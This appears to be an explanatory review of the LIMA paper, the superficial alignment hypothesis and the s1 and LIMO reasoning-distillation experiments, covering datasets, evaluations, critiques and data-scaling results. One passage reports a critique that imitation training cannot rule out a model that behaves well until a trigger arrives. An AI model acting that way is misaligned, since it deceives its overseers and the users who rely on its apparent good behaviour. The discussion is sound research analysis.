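# LIMA, the superficial alignment hypothesis and reasoning distillation from few examples

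## What did LIMA show, and what does the superficial alignment hypothesis say?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model acquires nearly all of its knowledge during the first and largest stage of its training, and that later training mostly settles the form of its answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *LIMA*, where they turned a raw language model into a chat assistant with only 1,000 examples. Human judges preferred its answers to those of an OpenAI model that had gone through much more elaborate training. In 2025 two projects, s1 and LIMO, applied the same argument to long mathematical reasoning, training on 1,000 and 800 worked solutions respectively.

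"Alignment" in this literature means making a model into an assistant that responds helpfully to requests. The word has a broader meaning in AI safety, and some of the early disagreement over LIMA came from confusing the two meanings.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text that often contains trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, also gives the correct name,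 adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

Post-training is everything that happens after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to prompts, token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Unlike SFT, RLHF gives the model feedback on which of its own responses are better and which to avoid. A newer form of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check them.

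Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A reasoning trace is the long written working that some models produce before they answer. The later experiments, s1 and LIMO, distilled reasoning traces from stronger models. LIMA used examples written by people, with no distillation or reasoning traces.

### The hypothesis and its corollary

Zhou and colleagues define the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that a model gets nearly all of its "knowledge and capabilities" from pretraining, while alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats" to use in conversation with people. Pretraining text from the web includes quarrels, exam papers, advertisements and patient expert advice, and a base model can continue any of them. According to the hypothesis, alignment teaches the model to respond consistently in the style of the patient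 expert advice.

The definition combines two claims, that capabilities come from pretraining and that alignment selects a style and format. Zhou and colleagues infer that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model "sufficiently". They never define "sufficiently", and much of the later dispute is about what it means. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, take the corollary to mean that a few examples can saturate a model's performance on a task, which is a much stronger claim and much easier to refute. "Knowledge" and "capabilities" are no more precise, which led Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) to propose a formal definition in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

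Either claim could be true without the other. A thousand examples might be enough to teach a model a pleasant chat manner, even if a million would have taught it something new. Pretraining might also supply every ability a model will ever show, while some of those abilities need much more training to appear reliably. An experiment with a small dataset therefore tests the corollary directly and the rest of the hypothesis only by inference. Examining the model's internal representations is a more direct test. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that, if the hypothesis is right, post-training should leave these representations largely intact and change how the model turns them into an answer.

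### A thousand examples

The LIMA training set contained 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Of these examples, 750 came from community websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 short stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. The paper's introduction says that the team wrote the other 250 by hand, but its breakdown of the data lists 200 handwritten examples and 50 lightly edited ones from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. The wikiHow articles are so long that they account for about half of all the tokens.

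Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts and uniform responses, in line with the hypothesis. They kept only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and removed any that were very short, very long, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. The responses they wrote themselves often acknowledged the question before answering it. Thirteen of the prompts they wrote were malicious or toxic to some degree, and the responses to these declined all or part of the request.

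The team then fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on this set for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, without reinforcement learning. They chose which version to keep by hand from those saved between the fifth and tenth epochs, based on answers to 50 held-back prompts. They did this because the usual measure, how well a model predicts unseen text, was a misleading guide to answer quality. As training continued, the model became worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange text, but ChatGPT rated its answers increasingly highly.

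For the main evaluation, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. A second group of the paper's authors wrote 230 of these, and the rest came from Reddit. For each pair, a worker chose the better answer or said that neither was significantly better. Workers rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, the OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The authors also graded 50 of LIMA's answers and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures.

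Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that vary one ingredient at a time, to find out what made the small dataset work. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and had ChatGPT grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6. Two thousand varied Stack Exchange examples produced a better model than 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, although the team acknowledges that the two sources differ in other ways too. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by half a point. Scores stayed flat with up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples.

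That plateau is weaker evidence than it looks. All the extra examples came from one source, so the prompts stayed much the same, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the plateau to this lack of added diversity. The grading scale is also a problem, because none of its six descriptions mentions factual accuracy, and the top grade differs from the one below largely in organisation, such as the use of headings, bullet points and numbered lists. The scale would therefore detect a change in format but could easily miss a gain in correctness. It is also unclear whether careful curation was responsible for LIMA's results. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 longest responses from standard datasets, and GPT-4 and PaLM-2, acting as judges, consistently preferred these models to those trained on LIMA's hand-picked set.

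The paper's best evidence that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities comes from a smaller test. LIMA's training set contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and in 6 of 10 live conversations the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges. The team added 30 multi-turn dialogues, 10 of their own and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Adding six examples with formatting demands had a similar effect. The model could then write a marketing plan to a given outline, though its training data contained none. Thirty dialogues seem too few to have taught a model how conversation works. The sample is tiny and the authors did the grading, but the improvement is large, and the model could already hold a conversation of sorts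 before the dialogues were added.

### Does the evidence support the hypothesis?

Zhou and colleagues concluded that their results "strongly" support the hypothesis. An early rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, objected to the way the paper presents its headline figure. The 43% figure adds ties to wins, so judges strictly preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of cases. The full split looks like this:

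| LIMA compared with | LIMA preferred | Neither clearly better | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The post's author used a simple statistical model to divide the ties and estimated that LIMA would win 29% of contests against GPT-4 and 34% against Claude.

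The post also points out that the paper reports no scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense or truthfulness. The paper does report that LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but the team wrote most of those prompts and did not test any other model on them, so there is no comparison for the result. The post also objects that developers use RLHF largely to make harmful and false answers rare, an effect that a vote on ordinary prompts would hardly measure. Finally, it argues on theoretical grounds that imitation alone cannot rule out a character who behaves well until some trigger arrives, because a small set of good responses is consistent with such a character.

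Several readers thought this criticism went too far. One replied that the hypothesis makes no claim about eliminating bad responses, which is fair, since the word "sufficiently" doesn't imply that. Another pointed out that GPT-4 was a very hard comparison because it was the best model available. A third doubted that the missing benchmarks mattered, because alignment training rarely improves scores on tests of general capability. If so, the paper could easily have supported its claim about where a model's capabilities come from by showing that the base model, LIMA and a heavily post-trained version all scored about the same.

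The post does not mention that GPT-4, Claude and Bard each started from a different base model, which makes their comparisons with LIMA hard to interpret. When GPT-4 beats LIMA, the cause may be better pretraining, which would support the hypothesis, or more extensive post-training, which would count against it. Preference figures cannot separate the two. Only Alpaca 65B started from the same LLaMA model as LIMA. The team fine-tuned it on 52,000 machine-generated examples, and it lost to LIMA by 26% to 53%, so a small, carefully curated dataset beat a large, machine-generated one. The comparison does not show whether a large, carefully curated dataset would have done better still, or whether adding RLHF would have helped.

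Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, came closer to the missing control, though on much smaller models. They compared the Llama-2 base models, the same models fine-tuned on LIMA's data, and Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own fully post-trained version. On school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 3.7%, the LIMA version 5.8% and the chat version 23.0%. On harmful requests, where a lower harm score is safer, fine-tuning on LIMA's data raised the average from 3.84 to 4.63, while the chat version scored 1.00. These gaps show that a chat-style evaluation can miss large differences in mathematical ability and safety. However, a dataset with little mathematics and 13 refusals was unlikely to do well on either test, so the results are stronger evidence about LIMA's thousand examples than about datasets of that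 size in general.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) exposed a more general weakness of preference votes in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which appeared in the same month as LIMA. They fine-tuned open models on large collections of ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without specialist knowledge or much time missed the errors. Raghavendra and colleagues later found that an AI judge can also favour mathematical answers that are mostly wrong.

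These findings cast doubt on LIMA's evaluation but support its hypothesis. If training on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations changes a model's style but not its knowledge, then this kind of fine-tuning does seem superficial. Gudibande and colleagues also found that using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. However, training on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers, all of the type found in one factual benchmark, sharply raised accuracy on that benchmark. The benefit of fine-tuning seems to depend on how closely its examples match the test.

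Lambert is more critical than most. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but says these gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. He also notes that Meta would not train its own Llama chat models on LIMA's dataset alone.

### An assistant without any fine-tuning

For chat, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) soon gave the hypothesis better support than LIMA had. The researchers first measured what post-training changes. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers, given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. Lower-ranked tokens were mostly words such as "However" and "Thank", along with apologies and safety disclaimers. Almost all factual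 words were at positions where the two models agreed, and the models differed less as an answer went on.

However, the share of tokens that change is an imperfect measure of how much has changed. At each step the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun, and a good opening helps it continue well. A single token can also decide whether an answer is right. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a chat model correctly adds up a bakery bill to 694 dollars. Given the same working, the base model would have written an 8 in place of the 6, which makes the total wrong but barely affects the share of tokens that change.

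Lin and colleagues then tried to turn a base model into an assistant without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts about 1,000 tokens in front of the user's question, made up of short instructions and three example answers. The examples share a style: a friendly opening, a detailed list where one is useful, and a closing summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results on a five-point scale for helpfulness, factuality, safety and three other qualities. With this prompt, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. Llama-2-70b scored 4.74, against 4.67 for the version trained with RLHF. The smaller Llama-2-7b scored 4.33, below the 4.47 of its RLHF counterpart but well above the 2.90 it scored without the examples. Because URIAL doesn't change the model's weights, any ability the answers show must come from pretraining or the prompt, which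 is a much clearer inference than LIMA's preference figures allow.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found weaker results for URIAL in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, which tested it on MT-Bench, an established set of two-turn conversations scored out of ten. With URIAL's prompt, Llama-2-70B scored 7.11, close to the official chat model's 7.20, but the newer Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 against 8.74. Most of the other models also trailed their fine-tuned versions, usually by more on the second turn than on the first. Part of URIAL's success also came from its settings for generating text. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns without examples and 7.00 with them. This somewhat supports the hypothesis, since the base model could already follow instructions tolerably well. The wider gap for newer models may reflect the limits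 of prompting, or Meta's post-training may have improved between generations in ways that three examples could not reproduce.

Lin and colleagues found that the open models they tested, including those using their prompt, were weak at coding and mathematics. They accepted that fine-tuning might still be necessary for both, and for interactive agents.

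## How did s1 and LIMO carry the argument over to long-chain reasoning?

Competition mathematics is a harder and fairer test of the superficial alignment hypothesis than chat, because a confident style cannot make a wrong answer correct. In early 2025, two teams reported large gains on such problems from about as many examples as LIMA used.

s1 and LIMO both responded to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model that does better when it can write a longer trace. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish its method. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, then matched o1 with its R1 model, using reinforcement learning on millions of samples. s1 and LIMO tested how much of this performance a small set of worked solutions could achieve. Each paper shared an author with LIMA. Luke Zettlemoyer and a colleague proposed cutting s1's data to 1,000 examples, and Pengfei Liu was LIMO's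 corresponding author.

The most closely watched test in both projects was AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it and guessing rarely helps. But each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in score mean little.

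### How s1 chose its thousand examples

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from the web. The rest included science olympiad questions, AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, and 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability. Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a trace and an answer for each question. The team then filtered the full set in three steps.

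1. **Quality.** They removed questions on which the Gemini service had returned an error, then those with formatting faults such as references to missing images. This left 51,581.
2. **Difficulty.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two of Alibaba's instruction-tuned models, attempted every question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked their answers. The team dropped any question that either model solved, leaving 24,496.
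3. **Diversity.** Claude sorted the questions into domains such as geometry and quantum theory. The team repeatedly picked a domain at random and then a question from it, favouring those with long traces. They ranked a domain's questions by trace length and gave the question at rank *r* a weight of 2^−*r*, so each was half as likely to be chosen as the one ranked just above it.

The team took 384 questions directly from sources they considered reliable, including past AIME problems that Gemini had answered correctly, and the random draw supplied the rest. The final 1,000 examples covered 50 domains and contained 4.7 million tokens.

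Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The model went through the data five times, learning to reproduce the traces and answers but not the questions. Its score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME24 (from 8 problems to 15), from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, an easier set of 500 competition problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early release of o1, had scored 44.6% on AIME24 and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond, so s1 caught up with it in mathematics but remained well behind in science.

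To test their selection method, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other sets of 1,000 examples from the same collection. A random set gave 36.7% on AIME24. A set spread evenly across domains, without regard to difficulty, gave 26.7%, no better than the starting model. The 1,000 longest traces also seem to have done worse than the chosen set, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference just reaches zero. Having a thousand traces from a strong teacher therefore did not guarantee a good score on AIME24. Selection mattered much less on MATH500, where every set of 1,000 gave between 90.4% and 93.0%. Training on all 59,029 examples gave no clear improvement over the chosen 1,000 on any of the three tests.

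The chosen set's advantage on AIME24 may come from its past AIME problems rather than from difficulty and diversity. The method deliberately favoured these problems, whereas a random 1,000 would contain only about 15 of them. The team checked for overlap with the test questions, but training on past problems from the same exam could still help. Gudibande and colleagues had found that fine-tuning helped most when its examples closely resembled the test.

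In a separate experiment, s1 limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which cut off the endings of 74% of them, often including the answer. The model trained on these examples scored only 30.0% on AIME24, although it wrote an average of 20,721 tokens per problem. The model trained on complete examples scored 50.0% with an average of 6,984 tokens. Much of the benefit of training seems to have depended on seeing how long reasoning reaches a conclusion.

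### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues also introduced budget forcing, a way to control how long a model reasons without changing its weights. The model normally writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning and is ready to answer. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts this marker early, and the model answers from what it has written so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and appends "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

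In the team's example, the model has to count the r's in "raspberry". It spells the word out, misses one r and gets two. When the software adds "Wait" instead of letting it stop, the model rereads the question, counts again and answers three.

Blocking the marker four times in this way raised s1's AIME24 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems solved. The benefit levelled off at six times, and blocking too often could trap the model in repetitive loops. The choice of word made little difference. After two interventions, "Wait" gave 53.3%, only one problem more than the 50.0% from "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word.

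The team compared budget forcing with other ways of controlling length, measuring how reliably each kept to a limit, its best accuracy, and its average gain in accuracy per extra token of reasoning. Stating a token limit in the prompt worked in only two runs out of five, because the model could not count its own tokens, and the best score was 40.0%. When the team instead generated answers repeatedly until one was short enough, accuracy fell as they allowed longer answers. They suggest that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, and long ones from attempts that went wrong and had to backtrack. Longer reasoning therefore does not always improve accuracy, though an extra check can sometimes correct a wrong answer.

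Budget forcing seems to support the idea of elicitation. Like URIAL's prompt, it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must already be able to correct its answer. But the model had been fine-tuned on a thousand traces, many of which presumably contain this kind of rechecking and may have taught it. The effect was also inconsistent. Adding "Wait" four times raised s1's score on the 2025 AIME from 26.7% to 36.7%, but it made no difference to s1.1's score on the 2024 or 2025 exam. That model, released a week after s1, was trained on the same questions with traces from R1.

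### How LIMO chose its 800

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model, but used only mathematics problems and selected them more strictly. The team began with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. A much stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then tried each remaining problem 32 times. The team kept the 2,125 problems that the stronger model solved between one and three times, which were close to the limit of what it could do.

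Three reasoning models, including R1, wrote solutions to these problems. LIMO scored each solution by its length and by how often it used words associated with careful reasoning, such as those that signal checking or tentative exploration. It kept the 800 problems with the highest-scoring solutions. s1, by contrast, ignored the wording of a trace and did not require its answer to be correct.

LIMO raised AIME24 accuracy from 16.5% to 63.3%. An earlier version of the paper used 817 examples and reported 57.1%, so later work cites both sets of figures. The reported gain is about twice s1's, but the two teams measured accuracy differently. Ye and colleagues averaged over several randomly sampled answers per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues generated one answer, always choosing the most probable next token. This probably explains much of the difference between their figures for the same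 starting model, 16.5% and 26.7%.

The first version of the paper also describes two tests of what made the examples effective. In one, Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five quality levels by how well they explained and checked their steps. Models trained on the best solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME24 and about 12 points higher on MATH500 than models trained on the worst. Since the models trained on better solutions also wrote longer answers, the test cannot fully separate quality from length. Zhao and colleagues had raised a similar problem for LIMA when their datasets of the longest responses beat its hand-picked one.

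The other test varied the problems. R1 wrote solutions to three sets of 500 problems, and the team trained a model on each set. Training on past AIME problems produced a score of 51.5% on AIME24, 16 points higher than training on easier problems did. Some of that gain may have come from using problems from the same exam as the test. But this model also scored highest on MATH500, at 91.2%, even though only the other two sets came from the same source as MATH500. This is fairly good evidence that difficulty itself helped.

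### From the alignment hypothesis to the LIMO hypothesis

Muennighoff and colleagues explain their result much as LIMA does. They suggest that a model's trillions of tokens of pretraining data include large amounts of reasoning, so the ability is already present and fine-tuning "just activates it". They compare this directly with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but they offer it as a conjecture and include no experiment designed to test it.

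Ye and colleagues build a more explicit theory. Their LIMO hypothesis holds that sophisticated reasoning can emerge from very few demonstrations if pretraining has thoroughly covered the relevant knowledge. The number of examples needed, which they call the elicitation threshold, depends on two things:

- how complete the model's pretrained knowledge is;
- how well the examples show the model how to use that knowledge, with enough written working to do so.

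According to the hypothesis, the complexity of a task does not in itself determine how many examples a model needs. If the model knows the relevant mathematics, a very hard kind of problem could need no more examples than an easy one.

The theory is also meant to explain why this result came two years after LIMA. Ordinary web text was enough to prepare a model for chat, but competition mathematics needed far more specialised pretraining. Ye and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning alone, about twice their figure of 1.8 trillion for all of Llama 2's training data. Models also had to be able to write long reasoning traces, which LIMA's short answers did not require.

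LIMO's claim is more careful than LIMA's because it states conditions under which a small dataset should fail. But neither condition has an independent measure, so if 800 examples fail to teach a skill, a defender can always reply that the model lacked the knowledge or that the examples were poor. LIMO did compare Qwen2.5 with an older Qwen model, which addresses the first condition, but comparing two models cannot show how much knowledge is enough. Its suggestion that a minimal set of examples could activate any reasoning ability, however complex, goes well beyond its tests, which were mostly mathematics exams.

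Yang (2026), one of s1's lead authors, later stated the argument more strongly in a Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*. Yang argues that if 1,000 examples are enough to elicit strong reasoning, the ability "must already be latent in the pretrained weights", and that fine-tuning teaches the model to format it as an explicit chain of thought. Yang concludes that pretraining sets the ceiling on performance and that no later training can bring out an ability the model did not acquire during pretraining.

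That conclusion does not follow from the experiment. The s1 result shows that a small dataset can produce a large gain, and latent ability is a plausible explanation. It does not show what much longer post-training could add, and Yang accepts that nobody knows whether a model trained on 1,000 examples could match one that DeepSeek trained on 800,000.

### Where the comparison with LIMA weakens

The three projects have similar example counts, but they differ in most other respects.

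| | LIMA | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA 65B, a base model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Source of responses | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Three reasoning models |
| Source of prompts | Community websites and the team | 59,029 collected questions | Tens of millions of problems |
| Main evidence | Preference votes | Correct answers | Correct answers |

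The most serious difference is the starting model. s1 and LIMO both call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct their "base model", but it is not one in the usual sense, because Alibaba had already fine-tuned it on more than a million examples and put it through several stages of reinforcement learning. Some of the reasoning ability that s1 and LIMO brought out may have come from that post-training. Most of it could still have come from pretraining on 18 trillion tokens, but these experiments cannot show the proportion. Fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on the same traces and comparing the results would be a more direct test.

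Format is also harder to separate from capability in reasoning than in chat. In LIMA, format mostly meant tone and organisation, and a model could adopt a friendlier opening without knowing anything more. A reasoning trace is part of how the model reaches its answer, since each step builds on the ones already written. A model that learns to check its work in writing has in one sense only learned a format, but it can now solve problems it used to get wrong. The extra text does not fully explain the improvement, because the starting model still could not match s1 when Muennighoff and colleagues gave it up to 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer. This shows that fine-tuning made correct answers more common, though the starting model may have found some of them occasionally.

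Zhou and colleagues deliberately avoided distillation, which other teams had used to build large datasets without manual work. The examples in s1 and LIMO, by contrast, depend on someone else's much larger training effort. Ye and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a resource-intensive search for good reasoning traces and their own method as a more direct way to get them. But R1, one of their teacher models, learned to write such traces through reinforcement learning, so their method relies on a search that DeepSeek had already run.

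The choice of teacher can make a large difference even when the number of examples stays the same. The s1.1 model used the same 1,000 questions as s1, with R1's traces in place of Gemini's. Without budget forcing, its score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME24 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on the 2025 exam. The second gain is seven problems out of 30, as many as the original s1 training had added on AIME24. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers consistently improved its performance with traces from an existing reasoning model, but struggled to do so with long traces they synthesised from scratch. The model trained on synthesised traces could reach comparable results, but it needed more steps of reinforcement learning. The scores alone do not show whether better traces bring out more of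 what is already in the model, as a defender of elicitation can argue, or teach it methods it did not have.

The number of examples also hides how much text they contain and how much work went into choosing them. An average s1 example has about 4,700 tokens, compared with about 750 for LIMA, so s1's training set is roughly six times as large in tokens. Gemini's traces for the full collection averaged 3,600 tokens, for a total of more than 200 million tokens of teacher output. The s1 team needed nearly all of this output before they could choose examples, because trace length was one of their criteria. LIMO's selection relied even more heavily on earlier training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model used to identify which problems were hard enough, had learned to reason from 800,000 examples.

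## Does more training data still help after the first thousand examples?

More data usually helps on reasoning tasks, although the gains shrink as datasets grow and scores on some benchmarks stop improving. The tests of dataset size in the s1 and LIMO papers were inconclusive, mainly because 30 test problems are too few to reveal a moderate gain.

### The original size tests

The s1 model trained on the chosen 1,000 examples scored 50.0% on AIME24 (15 of 30 problems), and the one trained on all 59,029 scored 53.3% (16 of 30). Muennighoff and colleagues resampled the 30 problems with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between the models each time, which gave a 95% interval of −13.3 to +20 points. The extra 58,000 examples might therefore have lowered the score by up to four correct answers, made no difference, or raised it by up to six.

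MATH500 gives a tighter estimate, with scores of 93.0% and 92.8% and an interval for the difference of −2.6 to +2.2 points. The extra data added little there, but both models were already close to the maximum. Training on the full collection took 394 processor-hours, compared with 7 for the small set.

In the same experiment, however, the model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples solved five fewer AIME24 problems than the one trained on the full collection. If that gap is real, more data can partly make up for not selecting examples carefully.

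LIMO's size test also suggests that more data helps. LIMO reports 57.5% on AIME24 with 400 examples, 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. The last increase amounts to only about two problems. But the pool held just 2,125 problems, so the largest set presumably included most of the examples that the scoring had excluded, and adding them did not visibly reduce accuracy.

Muennighoff and colleagues also list models that other teams trained on larger sets, but those models differ in more than the amount of training data. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B each used 17,000 examples. Sky-T1, trained on traces from an early Qwen reasoning model, scored 43.3%, while Bespoke-32B, trained on traces from R1, scored 63.3%. DeepSeek's distilled model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, but it started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B rather than the instruction-tuned one.

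Scores on AIME24 also vary from one run to the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the random seed that affects which tokens a model picks. The standard deviation of a model's score was between 5 and 15 points, and AIME24 was one of the two least stable tests. Running a model on different hardware could shift its AIME24 score by up to 8 points. The researchers recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

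The s1 score of 50.0% came from a single run, and two other evaluations got lower scores. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, averaged eight randomly sampled attempts per problem and got 35.8%. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, got 35.0%. The different sampling method may explain part of the drop. But the later s1.1 model scored 56.3% in Sun and colleagues' test, almost exactly its published figure.

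### Format levels off before accuracy does

Raghavendra and colleagues had already run a more direct test in 2024, using base models and benchmarks that were mostly much larger than AIME24. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on progressively larger sets, from 100 examples up to 10,000 where enough data existed. The tasks were school mathematics, factual questions that need several steps, coding and instruction following. Accuracy rose as a power law:

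*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

Here *P* is accuracy, *D* is the number of examples, and *b* is a constant fitted to the results. Multiplying the data by a given factor always multiplies accuracy by a fixed factor. If *b* were 5, ten times as much data would raise accuracy by 58%, say from 30% to about 47%. The formula must fail eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the curves did not flatten at 1,000 examples. They were least regular for instruction following, the task closest to what LIMA tested.

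To find out what the extra examples improved, the team had GPT-4o classify the errors in Llama 3's wrong answers. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 examples for mathematics and 2,700 for the factual questions. The superficial alignment hypothesis makes the same distinction between format and capability, but here capability also kept improving during fine-tuning.

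The same paper shows that a preference vote can hide such improvement. Llama 3 8B solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, after fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 GSM8K examples instead. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's own judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the GSM8K-trained model's in 0.24%. Such votes are not always misleading, since GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on the multi-step factual questions. But LIMA used a similar kind of grading in its test of dataset size, where results stayed flat as examples were added.

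A defender of the hypothesis can fairly reply that it only requires a small set of examples to be enough to make a good assistant, even if more examples could make the assistant better.

### Which problems need more data

Sun and colleagues came closest to repeating the s1 and LIMO experiments with different amounts of training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on between 100 and 20,000 of R1's mathematical traces, all with correct answers. They averaged the scores from several attempts at each AIME24 problem and sorted the 30 problems into four levels of difficulty.

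| Training examples | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| 100 | 40.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| 500 | 96.9% | 82.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 28.4% | 0.8% | 55.7% |
| 2,000 | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 | 100.0% | 91.3% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 62.9% |
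| 10,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 52.1% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| 20,000 | 96.9% | 93.8% | 49.0% | 0.0% | 63.8% |

Training on 100 examples made the model worse, so long reasoning seems to need more demonstrations than the short answer format that Raghavendra and colleagues taught. With 1,000 examples, the model solved nearly all the easy and medium problems. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 added 11 points to overall accuracy, about 9.5 of them from the hard problems. Accuracy on the hard problems almost doubled, a much larger change than the average over all 30 problems shows.

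The difficulty levels are partly circular. Sun and colleagues defined medium problems as those that models trained on small datasets, such as s1.1 and LIMO, solved more than half the time, so it is unsurprising that another model trained on 1,000 traces could solve them too. The steady rise on hard problems is more informative, and the team found a similar pattern on the 2025 exam.

They attribute the difficulty of the hard problems to unreliability at individual steps. If a solution has *n* steps, and the model gets step *i* right with probability *s*ᵢ, its chance of solving the whole problem is roughly *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ. Four steps at 90% each give only 66%. The team checked this by splitting a geometry problem into four smaller questions. The s1.1 model always answered the first two correctly, but got the third right 87.5% of the time and the fourth 37.5%. Multiplying these rates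 predicts 32.8% for the whole problem, and the model scored 37.5%. Predictions for LIMO and for QwQ-32B, a Qwen model with far more post-training, were also roughly right, but with eight attempts per question this is a loose check.

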